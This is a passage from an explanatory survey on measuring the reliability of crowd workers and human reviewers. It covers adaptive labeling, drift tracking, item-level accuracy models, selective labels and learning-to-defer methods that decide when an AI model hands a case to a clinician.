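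In this crowd, adapting does help. Karger and colleagues describe a simple method that divides 10,000 questions into groups of 100 and gives each group to one worker after another until two of them agree on every question. Two guessers would almost never do that, so the answers are almost certainly right. Finding two perfect workers for each group takes about seven answers per question on average. With the same number of answers, a fixed plan would still get at least 4% of the questions wrong. But the method only works if some workers never make mistakes. Two people who are each right 95% of the time would agree on all 100 questions only about once in 20,000 attempts. The negative result applies to the worst crowd with a given q, and real crowds may be less difficult.

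A saving of "no more than a constant factor" could also be large enough for a manager to care about. The sequential test described earlier can halve the number of questions, and Karger and colleagues' result doesn't rule out savings of that size. Their bounds are far apart. For q = 0.3 and an error rate of 1%, Karger and colleagues prove that about 565 answers per question are enough for a fixed plan to succeed, and that at least 7 are necessary.

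Learning who is reliable is still useful, even with a fixed plan. After collecting the answers, Karger and colleagues' plan estimates each worker's reliability by comparing their answers with other people's, and uses it to weight their votes. Without the weights, the number of answers needed grows as 1/q² instead of 1/q, where q is the quality of the crowd, so halving q quadruples the number needed instead of doubling it. The weights help only if there are enough answers to estimate them. In an experiment with 28 Mechanical Turk workers who compared colours, q was about 0.175, and the weighted vote started to beat a simple majority at around eight answers per question.

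Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, found a larger benefit from adapting by dropping the assumption that all questions are equally hard. In their model, even a perfect worker can misread an ambiguous question. In one of their simulations, a third of the questions fell into each of three levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | How often a perfect worker reads it correctly | Answers needed, relative to an easy question |
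|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 1 |
| Medium | 75% | 4 |
| Hard | 62.5% | 16 |

The last column is 1/λ, where λ = (2p − 1)² and p is the value in the middle column. For a hard question, λ = (2 × 0.625 − 1)² = 1/16.

A fixed plan can't adjust for difficulty, so it has to assign 16 units of effort to every question to reach a low error rate. If the difficulties were known, each question could get only the effort it needs, an average of (1 + 4 + 16)/3 = 7 units. The fixed plan therefore takes 16/7 ≈ 2.3 times as much effort. In general, this ratio is the harmonic mean of λ over all questions divided by the λ of the hardest one.

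Their adaptive method gets close to this without using each question's difficulty in advance, although it does require a rough estimate of how common each difficulty level is. It collects a few answers to every question, accepts the high-confidence labels, and sends the remaining questions to the next round for more answers. To reach an error rate of 0.2%, it needed 180 answers per question, compared with 360 for the fixed plan. The numbers are so high because 70% of the simulated workers guessed. In another simulation, where three-quarters of the questions were easy, the fixed plan was even more wasteful, with a predicted ratio of 4.9.

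The two results are compatible. In both, workers leave after one batch, so the system can't send more work to the good ones. It can only vary how many answers each question gets. Adapting gains little when questions are equally hard, because they all need about the same number of answers. When difficulty varies, a fixed plan pays for far too many answers to the easy questions.

Neither result applies to a hospital or a stable team of labellers, where the same people come back every day. Karger and colleagues expect that adaptive methods could do much better there, and conclude that getting the full benefit requires a good reputation system. With a stable group, one can also rely on a few well-chosen people, as in *Cheaper and Better*.

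Khetan and Oh define the right answer as the one most of the crowd would give, so collecting extra answers can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

### Costs that the formulas leave out

Bragg and colleagues' model assumes that dismissing someone costs nothing and that a replacement is always available. It therefore leaves out the harm to good workers who are dismissed by mistake, and the time it takes to recruit and train new ones. The required accuracy is 85%, but in their seven-question opening test, someone who is right 95% of the time has a 4% chance of failing, and someone who is right 88% of the time has a 20% chance.

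Unfair dismissals also make it harder to hire. Mechanical Turk workers rated employers with a browser extension called Turkopticon and discussed them on forums. Bragg and colleagues worried that a controller that dismissed good workers while still learning would earn its owner bad ratings, which is one reason they let it start from a conventional testing policy.

Dismissed workers can also return under a new name. Karger and colleagues point out that nobody has found a way to stop people from opening new accounts. Someone who is right 70% of the time passes the seven-question test about one time in three, so on average they would get in with their third account. Even someone who answers by flipping a coin passes one time in 16. If many dismissed workers return this way, newcomers become worse on average than the workforce as a whole, and the system has to test honest newcomers for longer.

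An adaptive plan also takes longer than a fixed one, because its next questions depend on the first answers, while a fixed plan can send out every question at once. In Khetan and Oh's method, the hardest questions go through every round. A doctor who needs a verdict within the hour may do better to pay for a few unnecessary answers than to wait.

Workers can also cheat on the gold questions. Bragg and colleagues describe workers who identified all the gold questions over time and wrote bots that answered them correctly and everything else at random. In the earlier example, if a bot got 30 gold questions right, the controller would calculate a 99.99% probability that it was the better kind of worker. On real questions, the bot would be right half the time and lose 2.3 points per answer.

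Asking fewer gold questions makes them last longer before workers learn them all. If 20% of questions are gold, a worker who answers 1,000 questions will see 200 gold ones, compared with 34 in the opening test calculated above. But gold questions are easy to spot if they all come at the start, and a worker who knows that only the first 34 questions count can stop trying at the 35th. Even a long-serving worker with an excellent record should therefore get an occasional gold question.

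## What if a person's accuracy changes with the hour or the item?

Occasional gold questions will soon show that a worker has started to guess, but slower changes are harder to notice. People get better at a task with practice and worse as they tire or lose interest. This change in error rate over time is called drift, and a system that averages all of someone's past answers will be slow to react to it.

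### How much people change

The best evidence comes from following the same people for a long time. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* records 6 million time-stamped answers from 2,413 workers over about six months. Workers answered three-choice questions, such as which pictured gesture differs most from the others, in sets that they finished within a day or so. On some sets, a worker's accuracy differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

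Much of that variation was hard to predict. For two workers with over 50,000 answers each, the correlation between accuracy on one set and accuracy on the sets just after it was a little over 0.3, so one result explained only about 9% of the variation in the next. Some of that correlation may have come from the questions, if easy sets tended to follow easy sets.

Large declines in accuracy within a single session seem to be rare. Mou and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each session in the ten-category picture task. Of the more than 2,500 annotators who passed the attention checks, nine lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. These nine are weak evidence of fatigue because each half contained only about 100 pictures, so chance alone could produce such declines. If everyone had a constant error rate of 10%, chance would produce about 17 of them, and at 5% it would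 produce about one.

Mou and colleagues also cite a larger effect, from a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, so false alarms rose from 17% to 28% of cancer-free cases. Fatigue could explain the change, but so could a lower threshold for flagging a case. If a radiologist with the median skill in the US screening figures lowered her threshold by this much, she would catch 97% of cancers instead of 93%. The comparison also includes differences between people if different radiologists read at different hours.

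How often a problem occurs can change accuracy too. People who search for something rare tend to miss a larger share of it, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A change of threshold could produce this without any loss of skill or attention. Take a reviewer with that same median skill (d′ = 2.44) who sets her threshold to make as few mistakes as possible:

| Share of cases with a problem | Problems missed | False alarms | Overall error rate |
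|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 5% | 49% | 0.8% | 3% |

Her overall error rate falls by more than two-thirds, even though she now misses half of the problems instead of one in nine. Radiologists don't let their sensitivity fall this far, presumably because they consider a missed cancer much worse than a false alarm. But a system that tracks only the overall error rate would record the change as an improvement.

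### The limit on tracking

Suppose a system estimates someone's current error rate from her last w answers, all to gold questions. With a short window, luck moves the estimate a lot. A long window includes answers from when her error rate was different. The variance due to luck is p(1 − p)/w. If her error rate rises by δ with each answer, the answers in the window are on average about w/2 answers old, so the estimate lags behind by δw/2. Adding the variance to the square of the lag gives

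mean squared error = p(1 − p)/w + (δw/2)².

This is smallest when

w = (2p(1 − p)/δ²)^(1/3).

If an annotator's error rate starts at 10% and rises by 0.05 percentage points per answer, the best window is about 90 answers. At that pace, the error rate would double to 20% over 200 answers. The table keeps the variance due to luck fixed at its value for a 10% error rate.

| Window | Error from luck | Error from lag | Typical total error |
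|---|---|---|---|
| 20 answers | 6.7 points | 0.5 points | 6.7 points |
| 50 answers | 4.2 points | 1.3 points | 4.4 points |
| 90 answers | 3.2 points | 2.3 points | 3.9 points |
| 200 answers | 2.1 points | 5.0 points | 5.4 points |
| 400 answers | 1.5 points | 10.0 points | 10.1 points |

Even with the best window, the estimate is typically off by about 4 points, and collecting more answers from her doesn't help because the old ones go out of date. If her accuracy changed eight times more slowly, the best window would be four times as long, but the typical error would only halve.

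These numbers assume that the system can check every answer. If only one question in ten is gold, her error rate changes by 0.5 points between one gold question and the next. The best window is then about 19 gold answers, and the estimate is typically off by 8.4 points, so the system could easily miss a doubling of her error rate.

If her error rate were known to be rising in a straight line, fitting a line to her record would remove the lag. But the pattern is seldom known in advance. If her error rate moves up or down at random, by a typical step of s per answer, the smallest achievable error in estimating it is roughly the square root of s√(p(1 − p)). With steps of 0.5 percentage points, that is again 3.9 points.

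The formula for the best window also requires knowing how fast someone drifts. In *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023) describe an algorithm that doesn't require this and instead adjusts the length of its window as the data arrive. They prove that the chosen length comes close to the best balance between the chance error of a short window and the lag of a long one. The method works without gold questions if people make their mistakes independently.

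No choice of window will show whether a change in accuracy is real if luck could easily have produced it. If someone's true error rate is 10% over one block of 100 answers and 20% over the next, the expected difference is only two standard errors. A manager who waits for clear evidence will often learn that the error rate has doubled only after the person has given a hundred or more answers at the higher rate.

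### A filter for changing accuracy

Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, track people with a particle filter. Instead of a single estimate, the filter stores a large sample of possible values for each person's accuracy, called particles. As Petuchowski and Lease (2014), in *TurKPF*, explain, a bigger sample gives a closer approximation to the full range of beliefs. In outline, it works like this:

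1. Start with a spread of particles for each annotator, all above 50% accuracy.
2. Before each new item, shift every particle up or down by a small random amount, since the person may have changed.
3. Average each annotator's particles, and use the averages to decide whom to ask.
4. Combine the answers into a probable label.
5. Weight each particle by how likely the annotator's answer would be if that particle were their true accuracy.
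6. Draw a new sample of particles in proportion to these weights, and return to step 2.

Here are steps 5 and 6 for an annotator with only four possible accuracies, all equally likely at first. The last column shows what happens when the system isn't sure of the label.

| Possible accuracy | Before | After a certain mistake | After disagreeing with a label that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
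| 60% | 25% | 40% | 31% |
| 70% | 25% | 30% | 27% |
| 80% | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| 90% | 25% | 10% | 19% |
| Average accuracy | 75% | 70% | 73% |

The random shifts in step 2 make the filter give less weight to older answers. They also make the estimate of a person's accuracy less certain when that person hasn't been asked for a while. If each shift is typically 0.5 points, 100 shifts without an answer add about 5 points of uncertainty.

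Donmez and colleagues report that the filter followed annotators' true accuracy quite well without gold labels, and produced significantly better labels than a majority vote of all annotators. But according to *Predicting Next Label Quality* (Jung, Park and Lease, 2014), this evidence came entirely from simulations. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) notes that the filter's assumptions were hard to check for lack of time-stamped data. The NetEase records could now provide a check.

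The filter assumes that the typical size of the random shifts is known and is the same for everybody, which is doubtful. Suppose the filter is set for shifts of 0.5 points, but an annotator's error rate stays at 10%. Because the filter keeps discounting her older answers, its estimate will typically be off by about 2.7 points however long she works. A simple average of all her answers would be off by only 0.9 points after 1,000 answers. A designer should therefore start with the simple average and switch to tracking only if people's records show more change than chance would produce.

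Another assumption is that accuracy is as likely to rise as to fall. Jung and colleagues studied crowd workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. They show one worker whose mistakes became more frequent and another whose mistakes became rarer. To allow for such trends, they give each worker a hidden score x, which changes with every answer:

new x = c + φ × old x + random noise.

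The chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The filter's rule corresponds to c = 0 and φ = 1, where the best forecast is no change. With c = 0.1 and φ = 0.9, and ignoring the noise, a beginner with x = −1 is right 27% of the time at first, 58% after ten answers and 68% after twenty, and levels off at 73%. A negative φ describes someone who tends to alternate between right and wrong answers.

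They compared this model with a worker's running accuracy, the share of all answers so far that were right. For all but seven workers, the model gave better probabilities for whether the next answer would be right. When the model skipped the predictions closest to 50%, the share of its predictions that were correct rose from 65% to 82%, but it made far fewer predictions. Doing the same with running accuracy didn't improve its predictions.

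### Predicting the next answer with few gold labels

That experiment checked all of a worker's past answers against expert labels, which no one would have in practice. Jung and Lease (2015), in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, therefore limited the number of these labels. They used 49 workers from the same collection, who averaged 134 answers each, and trained a separate model for each worker to predict whether the next answer would be right.

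Every model learned from the worker's first ten answers, which all had gold labels. One version used the remaining gold labels immediately afterwards, while the other spread them over the rest of the worker's record.

Jung and Lease also train the model on unchecked answers. They turn each one into two training examples, one marked right and one marked wrong. Each example's weight is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for how often the worker is right or wrong, based on the gold questions. If a worker got 8 of 10 gold questions right, the weights are 0.44 for the example marked right and 0.025 for the one marked wrong. They divide the weights by two for the second unchecked answer in a row and by three for the third, because the worker may have changed since the last gold question.

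The table shows how often the predictions were correct.

| Gold labels per worker | All used early | Spread out | All used early, plus unchecked answers | Spread out, plus unchecked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 56.1% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 61.8% |
| 25 | 64.3% | 64.4% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| 40 | 70.1% | 70.5% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| 60 | 75.2% | 75.9% | 79.8% | 79.1% |

With a gold label for every answer, the predictions were correct 80.7% of the time.

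Spreading out the gold labels helped only when there were fewer than 25, and mostly for workers whose patterns of mistakes kept changing. Learning from unchecked answers helped much more, by up to 5.5 points, compared with 0.5 to 1 point for one extra gold label. Once the models learned from unchecked answers, the timing of the gold labels hardly mattered.

The predictions were poor at realistic levels of testing. Fifteen gold labels already cover 11% of an average worker's answers. In Jung and colleagues' earlier study of a slightly larger group from this collection, 59% of the workers' answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have done about as well as the models with 15 gold labels. The best results required gold labels for nearly half of a worker's answers, which few projects could provide.

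The time a worker spends on a question is an easier clue to collect. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2016) assumes that each question has a range of plausible completion times, and that genuine attempts fall within it. Its method estimates this range together with the labels and each worker's confusion matrix. An answer that arrives far too quickly or too slowly has less influence, even if the worker has a good record. The resulting labels were up to 11% more accurate than those of existing methods. Answer quality rose with time on some questions, fell on others, and stayed the same on others.

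### When accuracy depends on the item

A person can also be reliable on one question and unreliable on the next without changing at all. The GLAD model from earlier handles this by basing the chance of a right answer on the person's ability α multiplied by the item's easiness β:

| | Hard item (β = 0.1) | Medium item (β = 1) | Easy item (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak annotator (α = 1) | 52% | 73% | 88% |
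| Strong annotator (α = 3) | 57% | 95% | 99.8% |

The two differ most on medium items, so a mistake there is strong evidence against the strong annotator, while a mistake on a hard item is weak evidence. The traditional version, from educational testing theory, subtracts the item's difficulty from the person's ability instead of multiplying. Very hard items then push accuracy towards zero rather than 50%, which suits trick questions that fool most people.

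GLAD makes one person better than another on every item, so it can't describe specialists. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise*, let each person's accuracy depend on measurable features of the item. They give the example of blurry scans, which are harder for all radiologists but trouble some more than others. In their model, the chance that a person is right is

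1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + γ))),

where x lists the item's features, w gives the effect of each feature on this person, and γ sets the person's starting level. If γ = 3 and each unit of blur subtracts 1, this radiologist is right 95% of the time on a sharp scan and 73% of the time with two units of blur. A colleague who loses only 0.5 per unit would still be right 88% of the time. Yan and colleagues report clear advantages over methods that ignore the item. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (2022) notes that later work got better results by replacing this formula with Gaussian processes, which can fit more flexible curves.

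Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, use a neural network for the same purpose. Their simulated specialists show what a single number can hide. Each one sorts questions into six types by the kind of answer expected, and is always right about one type. On the others, the specialist knows the answer 65% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Only 86 of the 5,452 questions ask about abbreviations, so the abbreviation specialist has an overall accuracy of about 71%. A system that stored only that number would give this specialist's answers on abbreviations far too little weight. (Here a confusion matrix would be enough, because the specialty is one of the classes. It wouldn't help with a radiologist who struggles with blurry scans.)

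These models need much more data. On Snow and colleagues' sentence task, 164 workers gave 8,000 answers about 800 pairs of sentences. The number of unknowns to estimate about the people and items depends on the model:

| Model | Unknowns |
|---|---|
| One error rate per person | 164 |
| Separate rates for each kind of mistake | 328 |
| Ability and item difficulty | 964 |
| Expertise based on 50 features of the item | 8,364 |

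The last model has more unknowns than there are answers. Li and colleagues' neural network has so many unknowns that they first train it on labels from a simpler method, such as a majority vote. The difficulty model has only ten answers for each item. If 80% of workers would get an item right, the share who do so in a sample of ten has a standard error of 13 percentage points, which helps explain why Paun and colleagues gained nothing from the difficulty model on this task.

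There is a simple rule for when one number per person predicts better. Suppose a reviewer's true error rates on different subjects have a standard deviation of τ around her average p. A separate estimate for each subject has a variance of about p(1 − p)/n after n answers on that subject. Using her overall average everywhere avoids most of this noise but ignores the real differences. Separate estimates are more accurate only when

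n > p(1 − p)/τ².

With an average error rate of 10% and a spread of 5 points between subjects, this takes 36 checked answers per subject, or 360 for ten subjects. With a spread of 3 points, it takes 100 per subject. Most workers on the sentence task gave far fewer answers than that, so a single estimate per worker was the better choice. The NetEase workers gave an average of 2,493 answers across six skills, enough for separate estimates.

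Designers can combine a person's overall accuracy with her accuracy on each subject, because shrinkage also works within a person. It pulls the estimate for each subject towards her own average. If her accuracy varies across subjects with a spread of 5 points, ten answers on a subject would get a weight of 10/(10 + 36) = 22%, and 100 answers would get 74%.

### Changes that the system causes

A system that learns who is reliable will usually send that person more cases, or harder ones, and either can raise her error rate. Take two reviewers, one of whom is better on both kinds of case:

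| | Error rate on easy cases | Error rate on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 25% |
| Bill | 10% | 35% |

Once the system rates Ana as reliable, it sends her mostly hard cases. If these make up 80% of her work and 20% of Bill's, her overall error rate is 21% and his is 15%. A system that compares these numbers will rank Bill higher and swap their work. Ana's error rate then falls to 9% while Bill's rises to 30%, so the system swaps them back. The ranking would keep reversing although neither reviewer had changed, and a drift tracker would make it reverse faster.

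The fix is to compare people on the same mix of cases. A hospital could assign a small share of cases at random, as in the study of pneumonia diagnoses, and estimate reliability only from those. Gold questions also work if everyone gets the same mix, including hard ones.

Extra work can make a reviewer less accurate as well as making her look less accurate. Suppose Ana's error rate starts the day at 10% and Bill's at 15%, and each rises by 0.05 percentage points with every case they review. If Ana reviews all 200 of the day's cases, she will make about 30 mistakes. Splitting the cases equally also gives about 30. The best division, 150 for Ana and 50 for Bill, gives 28.75. Managing fatigue perfectly therefore prevents only about one mistake a day in this example, and a fixed rota could achieve most of that gain without tracking anyone. A steeper decline in accuracy would justify more effort.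 Mou and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that models accuracy as a function of a person's workload so far.

If an AI system improves, so that 5% of the cases it sends for review contain a mistake instead of half, the reviewer may also start to miss a larger share of the mistakes, as in the earlier table. The miss rate the designers measured at launch would then be too low. They would have to measure it again with gold questions that contain problems about as rarely as her ordinary work does. That can take thousands of cases, and her threshold may have moved again by the time they finish.

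## How does a system learn when to rely on the one person it works with?

A small clinic may have only one clinician to review an AI model's verdicts. The system then can't use the agreement formula, which needs three people, but it still has to decide for each case whether the clinician or the model is more likely to be right.

Suppose the clinic has checked 50 of her verdicts and found that 46 were right, an accuracy of 92% with a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08/50), or 3.8 percentage points. On the next case the model is 88% confident, and it has been right on 88% of such cases in the past. Her lead of 4 points is about one standard error, and the 95% Wilson interval for her accuracy runs from 81% to 97%, so the system can't yet tell which of them to trust. If every accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 75% chance that she is more accurate than the model on such cases.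 Shrinking the 95% margin of error to 4 points would take about 177 checked verdicts.

For many cases, uncertainty about the clinician's reliability doesn't matter. The system should defer to the clinician if the model is 70% confident and keep the case if it is 99% confident. More evidence about the clinician helps only when the model's confidence is between about 81% and 97%.

### What each kind of evidence can show

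Evidence about a single reviewer can come from later outcomes, gold questions, cases that she unknowingly sees twice, and the model's own predictions. To see how these differ, suppose she is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no cases for two reasons. She learned a mistaken guideline, which makes her wrong every time on one kind of case that makes up 6% of her work. She also makes random slips on about 4% of the rest. With a very large number of cases, each kind of evidence would give this error rate:

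| Evidence | Her estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| Later outcomes, if they become known for every case | 10% |
| Gold questions with the same mix of cases | 10% |
| Cases she sees twice | At least 4% |
| Agreement with a model whose mistakes are unrelated to hers | 10% |
| Agreement with a model that learned the same guideline | −3% |

Later outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they can take months to arrive, and some never do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime, so outcomes can reveal only the judge's mistaken releases.

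Gold questions give results immediately and can include cases whose outcomes would otherwise stay hidden. But the clinic needs someone else to settle the answers, and the questions have to include the kind of case that the guideline gets wrong. Without those cases, her measured error rate would be about 4%.

Repeated cases need no answer key at all. If she is wrong on a particular case with probability e each time she sees it, and doesn't remember her first verdict, her two verdicts differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Let D be the share of repeated cases on which she contradicts herself. Averaging over all cases shows that her overall error rate p must satisfy

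p(1 − p) ≥ D/2.

This clinician contradicts herself on 7.7% of repeated cases, so her error rate is at least 4%. This lower limit covers only her slips, because on the guideline cases she gives the same wrong verdict both times, which looks the same as being right twice. If she remembers some of her earlier verdicts, she will contradict herself less often, and the limit will fall further below her true error rate.

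How well an AI model's consistency predicts its accuracy depends on the task. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, had the language model Qwen3-4B answer medical exam questions 20 times each. When all 20 answers agreed, the model was right only 79% of the time. On two sets of maths problems, though, agreement was a useful guide to accuracy.

The last two rows of the table use the model as a second opinion. If the clinic knows the model's accuracy from a separate test, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to hers, the clinic can use the earlier agreement formula to work out her accuracy. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the two agree on 82% of cases, and the formula correctly gives her an accuracy of 90%. If the model is just as accurate but has learned the same mistaken guideline as she has, they agree on 92% of cases, and the formula gives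 her an impossible accuracy of 103%. Showing her the model's answer before she gives her own could inflate the agreement in the same way.

### The model as a second rater

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, developed a method for using a model in this way when each item has only one label. Dawid and Skene's procedure fails here. It starts from the majority vote, and with one label per item the majority vote is that label, so everyone appears to be perfect. Their method instead works like this:

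1. Train a model on all the labels as they stand.
2. Treat the model's predictions as the right answers, and use them to estimate each worker's confusion matrix.
3. For each label, use the worker's confusion matrix to calculate how likely each possible class is to be the true one.
4. Retrain the model, giving each class a weight equal to that probability, and return to step 2.

A worker who is right 80% of the time is asked whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and both animals are equally common. If the worker answers "cat", the picture counts as 80% cat and 20% dog in the next round of training. A label from someone who guesses at random counts equally for both, so it doesn't affect what the model learns.

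The method works because random mistakes follow no pattern. A model trained on thousands of labels will usually predict the right class for a mislabelled picture, because the picture resembles others with correct labels. The labels of workers who are always right will therefore match the model's predictions more often than the labels of workers who guess. The method needs many labels from each worker and a model that hasn't memorised its training data, because the predictions of a model that had memorised every label would match every worker's labels.

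Khetan and colleagues tested the method with simulated workers on two image collections and with real crowdsourced labels on a third. They also proved that when workers are good enough, labeling many items once works better than labeling fewer items several times.

In that research the labels came from many workers, so one person's odd habits had little influence on the model. If the clinic's only clinician supplies all the training labels, the model will learn her guideline mistakes, because they follow a pattern. It will then disagree with her mainly when she slips, and her estimated error rate will again be about 4%. The method rules this situation out by assuming that a worker's chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, not on the particular item.

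A model trained on other people's labels is a better second rater only if those people didn't follow the same guideline. The clinic can test for this by having an outside expert judge some cases where she and the model agree and some where they disagree.

### When only some verdicts get checked

The 50 checked verdicts in the first example may not be a fair sample, because a verdict often determines whether anyone finds out if it was right. Suppose 1,000 cases include 100 real problems. The reviewer flags 70 of these, misses 30, and raises 90 false alarms. The clinic follows up every case she flags but only one in ten of those she clears.

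| | True rate | Rate among checked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems that she flags | 70% | 96% |
| Problem-free cases that she clears | 90% | 47% |

The checked cases include all 70 of the problems she caught but only about three of the 30 she missed, so she appears to miss almost nothing and to raise false alarms constantly. Medical researchers have long called this problem verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). The more general term in machine learning is selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

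If the clinic randomly selects which one in ten cleared cases to check, it can correct the bias by counting each checked case ten times. The three missed problems then count as 30, so her estimated detection rate is 70/(70 + 30) = 70%. The correction fails if staff choose cases that look suspicious, because those cases don't represent the rest.

The corrected estimate is correct on average but very noisy. If the sample had included one missed problem instead of three, her estimated detection rate would be 88%, and with five it would be 58%. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of a similar estimate and shows that part of it grows as 1/ρ, where ρ is the chance of observing a case. At ρ = 10%, that part is ten times as large as when every case is observed.

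A system that decides when to defer can also cause this problem. Suppose it gets feedback on the clinician's accuracy only from the cases it sends her, and it sends her cases only while her record is better than the model's 88%. If she is really right 92% of the time, there is a 19% chance that she makes at least two mistakes in her first ten cases. That would put her record at 80% or lower, and the system would stop sending her cases, so her record would never improve. Overestimates don't last nearly as long, because the system keeps collecting feedback. If a reviewer who is right 80% of the time starts with ten correct verdicts in a row, the system keeps sending her cases, and her record soon falls.

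*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example of how such evidence can confirm a rule without testing it. A decision-maker accepts only people with a certain trait and sees outcomes only for them, so the data don't show how the rejected people would have done. Everyone accepted succeeds, so each round of retraining pushes the model further towards favouring that trait, up to the largest value the model allows.

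Deferred cases may also be harder than average, so the clinician's record on them may understate how well she would do on the cases the system kept.

Sending her a small random share of all cases solves both problems, as long as the clinic can find out the right answers. It also adds few mistakes. Suppose the model is right on 97% of the cases it would keep and she would be right on 92%. Sending her 5% of them adds about one mistake per 400 cases and gives the clinic 50 of her verdicts to check for every 1,000 cases.

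### Random review on a changing stream

Random review also works when the cases keep changing. A pathology slide can contain more than 100,000 cells, and both the mix of cell types and their appearance vary from one region to the next. A confidence threshold chosen on the first region may therefore fail on later ones. Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, propose a method called CARED that handles the cells in batches:

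1. For each cell, the system uses the model's scores to make a list of plausible types.
2. If the list has only one entry, the system accepts it without review. Otherwise, a pathologist gets the list and can settle the case later.
3. The pathologist also labels a random sample of the batch, whatever the model's scores. In the experiments the sample was 10%.
4. If the lists for the sampled cells left out the pathologist's label too often, the next batch gets longer lists. If they rarely did, it gets shorter ones.

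An automatic label can be wrong only if the list omitted the correct type, so limiting how often that happens also limits the number of wrong labels. Because the sample is random, it represents its own batch even if that batch is unlike any before it. Zhang and colleagues prove that the long-run share of wrong automatic labels stays within the chosen limit, however the cells change. In tests on pancreas, lung and ovary tissue with a limit of 10%, up to 70% of cells skipped review. The limit applies to the average over all cells, so the error rate for a rare type could be much higher. They therefore also offer a version that enforces the limit separately for each type.

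CARED treats the pathologist's label as the truth, so it limits how often the automatic labels differ from the ones she would have given. If she is wrong on 5% of cells, the true error rate could be as high as 15%. Her labels can be used to measure the model's reliability, but measuring her own would require another source of correct labels for the sampled cells.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a way of training a system both to answer cases and to decide when a human should answer instead. A classifier predicts the answer, and a "rejector" decides whether to use that prediction or hand over the case. In the usual form, each training example includes the case, the right answer and the answer a particular expert gave.

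The standard training method, which Mozannar and Sontag introduced in 2020, treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total share of 1 among the possible verdicts and "defer", and training minimises the average of

−log(share of the right verdict) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer").

The first term rewards the model for giving a large share to the right verdict. The second rewards it for giving a large share to "defer", but only on examples the expert got right. With enough data, the best shares are proportional to how often each answer would have been right. Suppose that for one kind of case the truth is "yes" 88% of the time and "no" 12% of the time, and the expert is right 92% of the time. Dividing each figure by their total of 192% gives shares of 46% for "yes", 6% for "no" and 48% for "defer". "Defer" has the largest share, so the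 system hands the case to the expert, which matches the deferral rule from earlier.

The method can learn that the expert is better on some kinds of case than on others, so it doesn't need a single overall accuracy for her. But it needs her answers to a large set of training cases, and what it learns applies only to her. If she is a radiologist and another radiologist fills in for her, the system will keep deferring as if she were still there.

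### Adapting to someone new

*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) trained systems to adapt to an expert they had never seen. The new expert first answers a small set of cases with known answers. For a radiologist, these could be a few warm-up diagnoses on old scans before her shift. A neural network summarises her answers, and the rejector uses this summary together with the current case. A refined version gives more weight to the warm-up cases most like the current one, so it can recognise someone who is weak overall but good at this kind of case.

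A small simulation shows the benefit of adapting to each expert. The three experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and on one group of cases the classifier could do no better than a coin flip. A system trained on the average expert used the same rule for all three. The adaptive system, given 60 answers from each expert, never deferred to the worst one and sent the best one every case from the coin-flip group.

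In the main experiments, the systems received 50 answers per expert for everyday pictures and traffic signs, and 140 for skin lesions. The adaptive systems clearly beat the average-expert system when experts had very different strengths, but the advantage shrank as the experts became more alike. Without any warm-up answers, the network-based version handled nearly 99% of cases itself. That is cautious if the model is good, but it would also mean the system learned almost nothing about the new expert from her work.

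All of these experts were simulated, and they differed greatly. In the most varied group, an expert labelling everyday pictures was always right about one of the ten categories and right only 19% of the time on the others. Fifty warm-up answers give about five per category, which is plenty to tell 100% from 19%. As the clinician in the first example shows, 50 answers aren't enough to tell 92% from 88%, even when all of them are used to estimate a single accuracy.

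*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses a few of a person's answers to predict how they would answer many other cases, then trains the deferral system on those predictions. This can fill in a pattern that the known answers suggest, but it can't reveal a weakness that none of them touched on.

### Learning during use

A system can also start with no record of the person and learn as they work together. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) calls this a cold-start problem, in which the system must decide on every case whether to call the expert. Several methods from 2026 learn during use, and they differ mainly in what they observe. Mou and colleagues' method tracks an expert whose accuracy changes, and Dang and colleagues' method allows for a changing group of experts. The method in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier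 and colleagues, 2026) learns to correct an expert's answers before using them. Saketos and colleagues' method defers to experts who have a queue of waiting cases.

| Method | What the system observes | Who played the expert in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | Whether the expert was right, on deferred cases only | Simulated experts, and recorded answers from three real annotators |
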